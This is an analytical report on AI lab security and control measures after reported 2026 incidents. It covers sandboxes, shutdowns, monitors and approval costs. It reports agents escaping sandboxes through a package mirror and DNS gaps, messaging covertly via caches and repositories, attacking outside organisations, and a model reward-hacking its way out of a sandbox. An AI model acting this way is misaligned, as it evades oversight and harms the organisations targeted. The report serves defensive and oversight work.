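Giving agents identities is partly routine, because cloud services already issue temporary credentials to programs automatically. Deciding what each credential should allow is the hard part. If a lab runs 30,000 agents at a time and each task lasts an hour, it needs 720,000 identities a day. People can't set permissions for that many, so software has to infer them from the task, and a mistake in that software would affect thousands of agents.

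Ordinary sandboxes mainly stop a program from changing things outside the sandbox, and their builders may pay less attention to what the program can learn from inside. In April 2026 AISI reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

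Monitoring for intent is the least mature item in the table. A bank's fraud team can tune its software on many confirmed frauds, but Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overstepping to test its automated reviewer on. A lab can build a first classifier quickly but will need much longer to collect enough cases to know how well it works.

### Shutting things down

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders stopped six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. The company also cut off its research environment's network access that day, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

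AISI ended its runs within about an hour of its alert. According to DataCentreNews UK, AISI also disabled internal access to the most advanced models under review and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and notify affected users.

Steps like these need little new engineering. They require someone with the authority to stop the work and a complete list of what to stop. OpenAI's list left out a saved version of the research model. A lab can prepare the list and assign the authority before anything goes wrong, and this is probably the easiest preparation available to it.

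A shutdown also gives a company time to make repairs. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments (the tasks it trains models on) for about a month. Staff had been adding environments faster than the company could check them, and messy code had built up in the software that runs them. During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt that software and its review process, and required every repaired environment to pass a new check before returning to training.

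After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments again, this time for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending an improved classifier.

### Building replacements

Anthropic began its largest security effort in early April, before any of these incidents became public. Its security team directed a company-wide push to harden defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic says it acted then because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its internal agents had outgrown its access controls and monitoring, and new infrastructure was appearing too quickly for a security operation of fixed size to keep up with.

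Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and the company says most had done so by early summer. If those 150 engineers each spent ten weeks on this work, they contributed nearly 30 person-years of labour.

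That labour went largely into established controls, such as blocking outbound traffic by default and retiring shared services. It is good evidence that a large company can put such controls in place in two to three months if its leaders are willing to stop other work. But Anthropic hasn't published the exit criteria, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were. The company also wrote in May that it didn't expect to finish its wider hardening programme within the next few months. This means most teams had gone back to their previous work with much of that programme unfinished.

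The spring effort may have overlooked evaluations because exit criteria apply to teams. The open internet connection at Irregular, however, was in an environment that two companies shared and neither had checked.

OpenAI had to build under more pressure. After 20 July it wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised, and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its database and its storage. Its technical report of 26 August lists further improvements under the heading "Changes made", but many were unfinished. OpenAI was still restricting outbound access, deploying host sensors and developing a tool to stop evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. Continuous security testing by AI agents had only reached initial assessments.

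AISI, which had help from the NCSC, announced the first phase of its own changes on 1 October, about nine weeks after its incident. It has roughly 100 employees, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, so its whole staff is smaller than the group of engineers Anthropic reassigned. But AISI had much less to secure, because it tests models rather than training frontier ones on giant clusters.

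AISI has released a toolkit for running agents in sandboxes and parts of its evaluation software, so smaller organisations don't have to start from nothing. These tools save engineering time, but each organisation still has to decide how much access an agent should have. Even with these tools, AISI gave its agents open internet access in July without monitoring the evaluation.

### Verifying the result

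OpenAI twice resumed work in an environment that agents could still get out of. They got out through the rebuilt package mirror in July and through a gap in the DNS settings in September, two months after the emergency shutdown.

One round of verification isn't enough, because later changes can open new gaps. Suppose a lab makes 1,000 infrastructure changes a week and one in 5,000 opens a gap. A new gap will then appear about every five weeks, so at least one will probably open during a two-month hardening project.

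Tests can also miss poor decisions about access. On 7 July, AISI published an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Less than three weeks later, AISI's agents began attacking real organisations. A search for misconfigurations would not have prevented this, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. A lab therefore has to review what its settings are meant to allow, as well as whether they work as intended.

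Anthropic says that since developing Mythos Preview it has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. It hasn't published results showing how well the clusters it hardened in the spring resist attack.

Once a test finds a flaw, the time to repair it depends on ordinary maintenance. The UK government's central vulnerability-monitoring service has helped cut the average repair time for known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to a speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Faster patching needs no new research, and it would have closed the flaw that OpenAI's agents used on 19 July, which had been public for weeks.

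### Agents as users or developers of a cluster

How much a lab has to build and verify also depends on what it lets agents change. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* distinguishes between agents that use a company's computing infrastructure and agents that develop it.

An agent that tests a learning-rate schedule works as a user of the lab's infrastructure. It submits jobs to a scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, and the infrastructure limits those jobs to what the agent has permission to affect. If an agent rewrites the scheduler itself, it is working as a developer. Suppose it changes the scheduler to fit more small jobs on each machine, and the new version sometimes starts a job under the previous job's identity. That job would run with the previous job's permissions, so the lab's permission tables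 would look correct but no longer describe what each job could do.

Redwood Research considers even the first arrangement dangerous. An agent with legitimate access to a model's weights could start an unmonitored copy, and an agent that generates training data could poison it. Neither agent would have to break any rule that a cloud provider enforces on its customers. Letting agents develop the infrastructure adds many more risks, because they could then rewrite the operating system's kernel, the network routers or the software that separates virtual machines.

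The amount of new code matters because people have to review it. If a careful reviewer can check 200 lines an hour, 20,000 lines of security-critical code take 100 hours, which a small team can do in a week. Two million lines would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. The agents may have changed the code before that review is finished.

Redwood Research expects several pressures to write new code, including efficiency, but is unsure how strong they will be. It uses a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, in which a leading company has 200,000 copies of a superhuman coding model, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Together they are equivalent to 6 million human coders, roughly 10,000 times as many as the company had in mid-2025. The company's computing power has grown only sevenfold, so each coder would have about 1,400 times less of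 it than before.

Human researchers often waste computing power to save their own time, for example by rebuilding a clean container for each job so that nobody else's software interferes. If AI agents make labour plentiful while chips are scarce, it could make sense to put many agents on one server and have them coordinate. The lab would then lose some of the separation that lets it control and trace what passes between agents.

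OpenAI's agents have passed messages through a processor's cache, so this is already a practical problem. Reserving part of the cache for each job would make such messages harder to send, but some of the cache would go unused whenever a job didn't need its share.

New hardware also creates pressure, because customers can now write programs that run inside some networking equipment. Agents might rewrite security-critical software to make it faster, although Redwood Research guesses that most gains in training efficiency will come from code that doesn't affect security.

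The remaining pressure comes from security itself. A company might replace off-the-shelf software because it fears hidden flaws, or rebuild a data centre for better physical protection and then have to write code that its cloud provider used to supply. Some of this is happening. OpenAI quickly redesigned its research environment after July. In October, Anthropic added goals for physical and platform security to its public roadmap because it is building more of its own data centres and using more bare metal, meaning machines without a cloud provider's software layer.

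Anthropic also says in its roadmap that it increasingly relies on models to write high-stakes code. This suggests that agents there already do some of the developers' work, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how much of its security-critical code its agents write. A lab could keep this share small by listing the components that enforce its boundaries and letting only people change them, while agents work freely on model code and experiments.

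### Limits on a surge of staff

Moving 150 product engineers to security helps most with work that splits into many small tasks, such as removing unused accounts or moving old services to a new login system. Product engineers often know these systems better than the security team does. Fewer people understand virtual machines, operating-system kernels and the networks inside a large cluster, and becoming an expert in any of them takes far longer than ten weeks.

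The labs haven't published figures on shortages of specialists, but Anthropic's priorities suggest that it is short of them. In May it delayed two ambitious security research projects by more than four months to move their resources to general hardening. Although the company could reassign 150 product engineers and pause most new features, it still couldn't run both the research and the hardening at full speed.

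Extra engineers can also create a queue for the specialists. Suppose 150 engineers each propose one security change a day and ten specialists can each review five. The backlog then grows by at least 100 changes a day. The lab has to accept that or review less carefully, unless it can sort the changes so that specialists see only the risky ones. Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring, when people had to judge every training environment that its automatic checks flagged and couldn't keep up.

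Old infrastructure also limits speed. In June, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on the package mirror through a flaw in a legacy part of its software. Old components are risky because few people remember why they exist, which also makes people reluctant to switch them off. A team can add a sensor to a machine in an afternoon, but it may need weeks to find out which experiments would fail without an old service.

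A surge of staff is also temporary, and after Anthropic's engineers went back to product work, someone had to keep applying the new rules as the company's infrastructure grew. Automatic rules reduce this work. If a cluster blocks outbound traffic by default, each new service starts out blocked and its owner has to ask for an exception. A team that instead searched for open connections would have to repeat the search every few weeks.

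### AI-written safeguards and AI-run tests

Labs are using AI to make up for the shortage of people. Agents can work through configuration files around the clock. Infosecurity Magazine reports that UK government teams also used frontier AI, in a series of internal hackathons, to find more than 400 software flaws in public-sector systems, which staff then patched.

Anthropic has a more direct comparison with human testers. Between April and September it ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, on the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It then gave the same task to an automated system, using eight questions and three generations of the classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. However, the test measured attacks on a text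 filter, which is a different skill from escaping a sandbox, and Anthropic was comparing its own system with outsiders.

Using AI to find flaws is safer than using it to write safeguards. If an agent reports a hole in a sandbox, an engineer can test whether it works. An untrustworthy agent might leave out the most serious holes, but the ones the engineer confirms are still real. Checking a sandbox that an agent wrote is much harder, because the engineer has to confirm that the code contains no mistakes, deliberate or accidental.

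Repairs fall between the two. A short patch for a known flaw is fairly easy to review, because the reviewer knows what it should do and can rerun the attack it is meant to stop. A patch that also tidies the surrounding code is harder to judge, so a lab could require agents to submit fixes and cleanup separately.

Labs also need a tester that is somewhat independent of the author, since two copies of one model may overlook the same case. They can combine simple connection checks with tests by people and by models from other developers, and have staff make the final decision on boundary code.

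Banning AI-written safeguards would also have drawbacks, because scarce specialists would have to do work that agents can do in hours, while the models they are trying to contain keep improving. A more practical policy is to use agents heavily for searching, testing and small repairs, and to let them write boundary code only as fast as people can read it.

### Anthropic's roadmap compared with its progress

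Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates. The company hopes that public deadlines will push its departments to coordinate, and it promises to try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them. The table covers the security goals and one related safeguards goal as of 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Broad hardening: a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Priority since May; goals for data-centre and platform security added in October |
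| Two "moonshot" projects: a mock high-security research environment, and checks on which model produced an output | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | Prototypes built; goals "broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
| "Eyes on everything": central records of all critical AI development, analysed by AI | 1 January 2027 | No progress update |
| Automated investigation of attacks by outside users | 1 January 2027 | No progress update |
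| Internal red-teaming that outperforms bug bounties | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |

The moonshot projects are more relevant to controlling agents than the completed red-teaming goal, which concerns misuse by people. For the first project, Anthropic built prototype environments with extreme security practices and ran real kinds of work in them to measure how much productivity fell. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon, and it had started putting other controls from the project into production.

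The second project checks that a model's output comes from a specific set of weights. This could reveal that someone had swapped the model or altered its output on the way to another system. The prototype runs on Anthropic's production systems. While developing it, the company began digitally signing all model output sent internally, and the signatures caught one rare, harmless error. Catching an accidental error is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the check would withstand an agent trying to evade it.

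"Eyes on everything" is the goal closest to the logging and monitoring that AI control requires. It covers concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. As of 19 October, Anthropic had just over ten weeks left to meet the goal and had published no progress update. It had, however, extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of agents by the end of August.

The dates also fit poorly with Anthropic's own forecast. The company thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its models could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, including "eyes on everything". In May it put broad hardening ahead of the moonshot projects because it expected greater safety benefits, but the target date for that hardening is 1 July 2027. If the forecast and the schedule both hold, agents could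 do most of Anthropic's research for several months before the company finishes securing the infrastructure they use.

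## What do these controls cost researchers?

Controls take up researchers' time and computing power, and sometimes stop work for weeks. Agents wait for approvals, tasks fail because a package or web page is missing, monitors use chips, and false alarms end harmless runs. The largest losses on record come from pausing whole programmes. OpenAI, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), wrote that meeting its stricter security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total.

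No lab appears to have published a controlled measurement of how much research output it loses to controls. A lab could measure this by randomly assigning similar tasks to tighter or looser controls and comparing the results. If the standard deviation of output across tasks is as large as the average, the lab would need about 1,600 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% loss. This is easier with agents than with staff, because a lab with thousands of agents could run that many tasks in days. The experiment would still not measure the loss from ideas that researchers never try because they expect a refusal.

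### Waiting for approval

Suppose a lab has 200 researchers, each researcher runs 20 agents, each agent makes 5 requests a day that need approval, and a person takes two minutes to review each request.

200 × 20 × 5 = 20,000 requests a day

Reviewing them all takes 667 hours, or 83 eight-hour shifts. Each researcher would spend three hours and twenty minutes a day approving requests.

The agents lose even more time. An agent that runs around the clock and makes five requests a day needs an answer about every five hours. When its researcher goes home for 16 hours, it works for about two and a half hours on average, then sits idle until morning.

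If a second model decides 98% of the requests, people can review the remaining 400 in about 13 hours, or four minutes per researcher. Each agent needs a person only once every ten days, so few wait overnight for an answer. A rate of 98% is plausible, since only three of the 720 requests in OpenAI's published snapshot ended with the agent asking its user what to do.

Twenty agents per researcher is more than OpenAI's average this summer. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. At that level, the same lab would have 1,000 requests a day, which people could review in 33 hours. Until June, though, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its researchers, so a lab that plans for its current queue may soon have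 a much longer one.

Automation also brings back some risk. If 20 of the 20,000 daily requests are dangerous and the reviewing model catches 90% of them, two still get through each day, or about 60 a month. Tired people could do worse. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they would approve about 17 of the 20.

On these numbers, automation protects better against isolated mistakes, but one reviewing model may approve the same dangerous request from any of 4,000 agents. The lab can use some of the time it saves to look for such errors. If people recheck a random 2% of the automatic approvals, they spend another 13 hours a day and have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one of the month's 60 dangerous approvals.

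The need for human involvement already limits how much agents get done. OpenAI found that over the six months to July, more than half of its successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Interventions include giving directions as well as checking work, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of review alone. Anthropic's backlog of flagged training environments in the spring is a clearer case of review holding up work.

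### Missing packages and web pages

Agents in a sandbox without internet access can use only what the lab has stored inside it. Suppose an internal store holds 99% of the packages that agents ask for, and a task needs 20 of them. If packages are missing independently of each other, the chance that all 20 are available is only 82%, so almost one such task in five can fail. Raising the store's coverage to 99.9% raises the chance of having all 20 to 98%.

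Such failures can cause problems beyond a failed task. OpenAI's agents started their message board because files were missing, so an agent needs a quick, permitted way to report that something is missing.

Moving existing work into a restricted environment also disrupts research. After OpenAI shut down its container service on 20 July and restored it with tighter limits, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reconfigured their workflows. About a month after the shutdown, Mia Glaese, who leads alignment work at the company, said "We are very far from everything running back to normal," as Forkast reported.

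OpenAI avoids some of this loss by letting models keep practising web tasks on a stored copy of part of the web, as cash.ch's *Nach Hacks* explains. Someone has to keep the copy up to date, and a task that depends on a page outside it will fail.

### Monitors and false alarms

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the inference it covers (running a model rather than updating it). The overhead varied a lot between workloads, and the company has since changed the system. A cluster that ran only monitored inference could do about 17% less work with the same chips. If monitored inference made up half its work, the loss would be about 9%.

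The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Monitoring that costs 20% as much as the inference would add about $120 a day for the median researcher and $1,400 for the heaviest users, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

Monitors that check an action before it runs also slow the agent down. If an agent acts every ten seconds and each check adds one second, it gets about 9% less done. A monitor that reads the transcript in parallel adds no such delay, but can't block the action.

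False alarms are most likely to interrupt long tasks. If a monitor wrongly ends a run once in every 10,000 harmless actions, a run of 1,000 actions has about a 10% chance of ending early, and a run of 10,000 actions has a 63% chance. Long runs are also where an agent saves the most human work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that the company's safety checks may interrupt legitimate long-running agent work.

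Pausing a run loses much less work than terminating it. If the system saves a run's progress every hour, a restart repeats half an hour of work on average. Without saved progress, terminating a run after three days because of a false alarm loses all three days of work. The difference matters more if staff have to stop work whenever they are unsure. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were expected to pause the activity behind a top-priority alert unless they could conclusively dismiss the alert within 30 minutes.

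### Pauses of whole programmes

The table lists the main pauses that Anthropic and OpenAI have described. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* gives the end date of OpenAI's September pause, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports the delay to Anthropic's next model.

| What stopped | Length | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its production training environments, from April | About a month | Anthropic withdrew over 10% of the environments until their owners fixed them |
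| Anthropic: most new product features, spring | Until early summer for most teams | Staff moved to security and related work |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations, summer | Brief for internal tests | Outside tests of unreleased models also stopped; both have resumed |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, summer | Several weeks | Some were still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release, summer | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training continued; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
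| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, September | 11 days, ending on 1 October | The company spent the time testing and repairing its controls |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller research projects continue |

Another example is OpenAI's withdrawal of its long-running research model, which had recently disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who called it a "well loved system" and said the company took it down "at expense to internal acceleration". OpenAI restored access after adding safeguards, but hasn't quantified the loss to its researchers.

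The closest thing to a measurement comes from a later restriction, on 7 August, when OpenAI limited Astra to its most secure research environments because of the model's hacking ability. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by about 2%.

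So the chips stayed busy, but researchers probably lost more than 2% of the value of their work. They had chosen to use those chips on Astra before the restriction, so they presumably thought the replacement projects were less important. The comparison covers one week, has no control group, and starts after the July shutdown, when overall training had already dropped.

Several other delays had causes that better sandboxes and monitors wouldn't remove. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", said its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Jain said that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted his company's six-week delay. Anthropic wanted better protection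 against theft of its model weights and better alignment. Delays like these come from safety work in general, and only part of the delay is due to control infrastructure.

More delays will become routine. OpenAI wrote in November that its new requirements slow the pace of its model releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, which somebody has to write and somebody else has to review.

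Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait before a newly trained, more capable model may help develop its successors, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Amodei has proposed that the law start with 60 to 90 days. If a lab trained a better model every four months, a 14-day wait would leave its researchers working with the previous model about 12% of the time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would raise that to 50% to 75%.

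### Workarounds in other workplaces

Friction can also undo some of the security that a lab's controls are meant to provide. In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse surveyed and interviewed employees about passwords. They found that people who had to remember many passwords and change them often tended to write them down. The researchers blamed this more on rules that fitted badly with people's work than on carelessness.

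Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed staff at two large companies for *The Compliance Budget* (2008). They argued that employees will put only limited effort into following security rules, and will start to ignore or avoid them when they demand more. An unnecessary rule can therefore make employees less likely to follow the necessary ones. Koppel and colleagues reported in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015) that hospital clinicians shared logins and left passwords on notes because repeated logins got in the way of treating patients.

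None of these studies covers AI labs, but a researcher with 100 approval requests a day would be under similar pressure. Some OpenAI employees had already reduced their prompts by allowing every command starting with "python". A workaround at a lab can also affect far more activity than a shared hospital login, because one broad rule may apply to every agent the researcher launches.

### Whether early controls cost less than incidents

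OpenAI's two training pauses in the table lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year. A control that slowed the same training by 1% all year would delay it by about four days, so preventing one pause of that length would make up for the lost time. A 10% slowdown would delay it by more than 36 days, longer than both pauses combined.

Avoiding pauses is therefore a strong argument for controls that take little work, but a weak one for controls that take a lot. Removing the package mirror's shared credential was easy, since OpenAI did it for new workloads within days of discovering the takeover in July. Removing it in the spring would probably have delayed the message board, though agents later got out through software flaws too. OpenAI also spent part of each pause building controls it would have needed anyway, so building them earlier would not have saved that time.

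Investigating an incident takes computing power, in addition to the time lost in a pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts estimated OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing power just to investigate the Hugging Face hack. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's leaders have also acknowledged that the September pause set the company back competitively. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

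When a lab's agents act without authorisation, other organisations bear costs that don't appear in the lab's budget. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and each may have had to check its systems. These costs, and the chance of an incident much worse than any in 2026, make expensive controls easier to justify. A lab that considers only its own research output will tend to build too few controls.

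Anthropic has some evidence that its month-long freeze was worthwhile. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to raise its score. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree, and Anthropic thinks its repairs in the spring are a major reason. But the experiment concentrated the bad environments, so it doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had left them mixed in with thousands of good ones.

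### Designs that cost researchers less

A good default environment can prevent most permission requests. In OpenAI's snapshot, agents would have made almost 14 times as many requests if every action had needed permission, including those inside the sandbox. A sandbox that already contains the usual datasets, packages and test tools also saves researchers setup work and gives them less reason to ask for exceptions.

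Labs can also change when agents ask for access. Before a researcher goes home, the agent could list the access it expects to need overnight, and the researcher could approve the reasonable parts together, set to expire in the morning. If the agent is unexpectedly blocked, it can save its progress and switch to another part of the task instead of waiting.

Agents can also help with the move to stricter environments. OpenAI's staff report that coding agents are particularly good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. The same kind of agent could find out why an old job fails in a new sandbox and propose a fix, while a person decides on any change to the sandbox's boundary.

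A lab should record how long each approval takes, how often false alarms stop legitimate work, and which missing packages cause the most failures. If one missing package causes 500 failed tasks a week, adding it is a better use of an engineer's time than reviewing 500 requests for internet access.

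## Where do these controls conflict with lab culture?

One reason researchers might resist controls is that the controls slow their work. They also change who can see a colleague's work, who can stop an experiment, and how much of an employee's day the company records. Few lab employees have described these conflicts publicly, so most of the evidence comes from company reports, a lawsuit and outside observers.

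### Open access and compartments

When a lab shares code, clusters and results widely, researchers can reuse each other's work, notice mistakes and find out why an experiment failed. Compartments limit this by keeping people and agents on one project out of other projects. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the saved versions of its internal research model into restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original research locations, and began replacing their keys.

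Restricting which people can use a model doesn't necessarily contain its agents. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model, but its agents still exchanged messages across separate runs. The restriction may also have made this problem harder to recognise, because few people had experience of how the model behaved.

Openness can also help a lab catch problems. OpenAI doesn't explain how an internal team came to see the message board in May, but a team that could see only its own runs would have been less likely to notice it.

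Agents make openness riskier because they can inherit an employee's access. Staff at OpenAI can give internal models access to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A document about gaps in a monitor does little harm if 2,000 colleagues read it, but an agent can use it to identify actions that nobody examines. A lab could keep most documents open to staff and block agents by default from those about controls. Staff would then have to do more of their work on controls without an agent's help, but they could still learn from each other. Model weights need stricter treatment because a disloyal employee, as well as an agent, could steal them.

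### Discretion and the cost of stopping

Researchers usually understand their own experiments best, and nobody can write a rule for every situation. Strict rules also stop harmless runs. But the person who knows a run best is often also the one who would lose the most if it stopped.

Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments, which is the clearest example of discretion going wrong. Anthropic suspects that imperfect quality control may have contributed to its incidents.

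The company hasn't said how many flags its reviewers dismissed, who the reviewers were, or why they made these mistakes. The spring backlog may have given them too much to review. Reviewers who had already seen many false alarms might also have expected the next flag to be false.

Another possible explanation is that the people deciding didn't have to do all the repair work a mistake would cause. Suppose withdrawing an environment takes its owner two days of work, while leaving a flawed one in training causes 60 days of repairs later across the company. Withdrawal saves the company work on average if the chance of a real flaw is above 2/60, or about 3%. But if the owner's team would do only three of those 60 days, withdrawal saves the team work only if the chance is above 2/3, or about 67%. The team could then have a good reason to dismiss a flag that was as likely to be right as wrong, and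 other teams would do most of the resulting repairs.

When a lab stops a team's run, it could give the team computing time from a central reserve and extend its deadline. Someone whose results don't depend on the run could decide whether it should continue. Anthropic expects to work more closely with environment owners to make its monitors more precise. That would help regardless of what caused the mistakes, but the owners shouldn't also decide whether a flag is valid.

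Under OpenAI's August rule, staff must pause a run unless they can dismiss the alert, so the burden of proof is on those who want to continue. On 27 June, by contrast, the company's on-call staff let the run continue.

The California Attorney General blames OpenAI's culture as a whole for the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations are unproven. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responds that the lawsuit appears to single out the company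 over a challenge every major lab has identified.

OpenAI's timeline supports the claim that the company continued testing despite warning signs, but doesn't establish why. Pressure to move quickly or a failure to pass information between teams could explain it.

### Ownership between teams

Security, alignment and research teams can interpret the same activity differently, and each can miss an emergency even when its interpretation is reasonable. If agents in a hacking test scan a network and leave each other notes, a security analyst may assume the test explains the scan, an alignment researcher may find the cooperation interesting, and the team running the test may mainly notice that scores are rising.

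OpenAI concluded from its incident that its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams sometimes need to work together to recognise new kinds of agent behaviour. Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour.

Having several teams watch for trouble helps only if they don't each expect another to act. If three teams each report a worrying sign 60% of the time, independently of each other, there is a 6% chance that nobody reports it. If each team assumes another will handle it and reports only 20% of the time, that chance rises to 51%. With a single team that knew it was responsible and reported 60% of the time, the chance would be 40%.

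It can also be unclear which company is responsible for a control, as when neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked the internet connection in their shared evaluations. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone at either company had seen unusual activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He wrote that Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed the question about unusual activity or fully explained when staff must escalate incidents to leadership. Someone may have been responsible for reviewing the logs, but outsiders still can't tell who.

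OpenAI plans to remedy this with a protocol for escalating reports of misaligned behaviour. Its triggers will include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another organisation's security. The protocol will also specify which teams must take part and who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. If these triggers had applied in May, the team that saw the message board would have had to report it even if nobody on the team thought it was important.

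A central response team may have too many reports to handle, or may dismiss a warning that specialists would have understood. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that oversee safety, but they can't act on warnings that don't reach them. A lab could let any team raise an alarm, require one named person to answer it, and let whoever raised it appeal to senior management if that person doesn't answer within a day.

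### Staff privacy and trust

A complete log of an agent's work includes the instructions an employee gave it. If the agent also has access to Slack, the log may contain messages from colleagues who never used the agent.

There are good safety reasons to record all of this. An agent may cause harm because an employee told it to, and exempting some staff leaves gaps in the record, as Anthropic found when an agent deleted jobs on its cluster.

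Employees who think managers may read every prompt could hesitate to ask an agent for help with a safety complaint. They might also switch to private tools, which would leave the lab able to see less of their AI use than before. Both risks are plausible but undocumented. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published rules on who may read staff transcripts or whether managers can use them in performance reviews.

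Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate would send some innocent work to human reviewers. An employee who runs 20 agent sessions a day runs 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of those for review, someone will read about five of that employee's sessions each year. To limit the intrusion, a lab could let people open a transcript only after an automated flag, record who opened it, and ban the use of transcripts in performance reviews. Staff also need a confidential way to raise concerns outside the monitored tools.

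The closest public evidence on trust is about outside assessors rather than logs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four organisations would independently evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved.

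Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised this restriction and said no assessor could access OpenAI's internal Slack. She argued that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Apollo's terms also limit what it can publish from discussions with employees. As quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they bar Apollo from publishing information based on these discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

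Some limits are reasonable, because assessors could expose trade secrets and Slack contains private conversations. But under Apollo's terms, an employee who isn't pre-approved can't discuss a faulty control with the assessors in any depth without OpenAI knowing. Von Arx is an outside critic, and her comments don't show that any employee has kept quiet for this reason.

### How staff weigh safety against other goals

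Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines how developers choose which safety measures to adopt. In its simplest model, a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness, so it picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. People who want more safety can invent measures that sacrifice less usefulness or persuade the developer to give up more.

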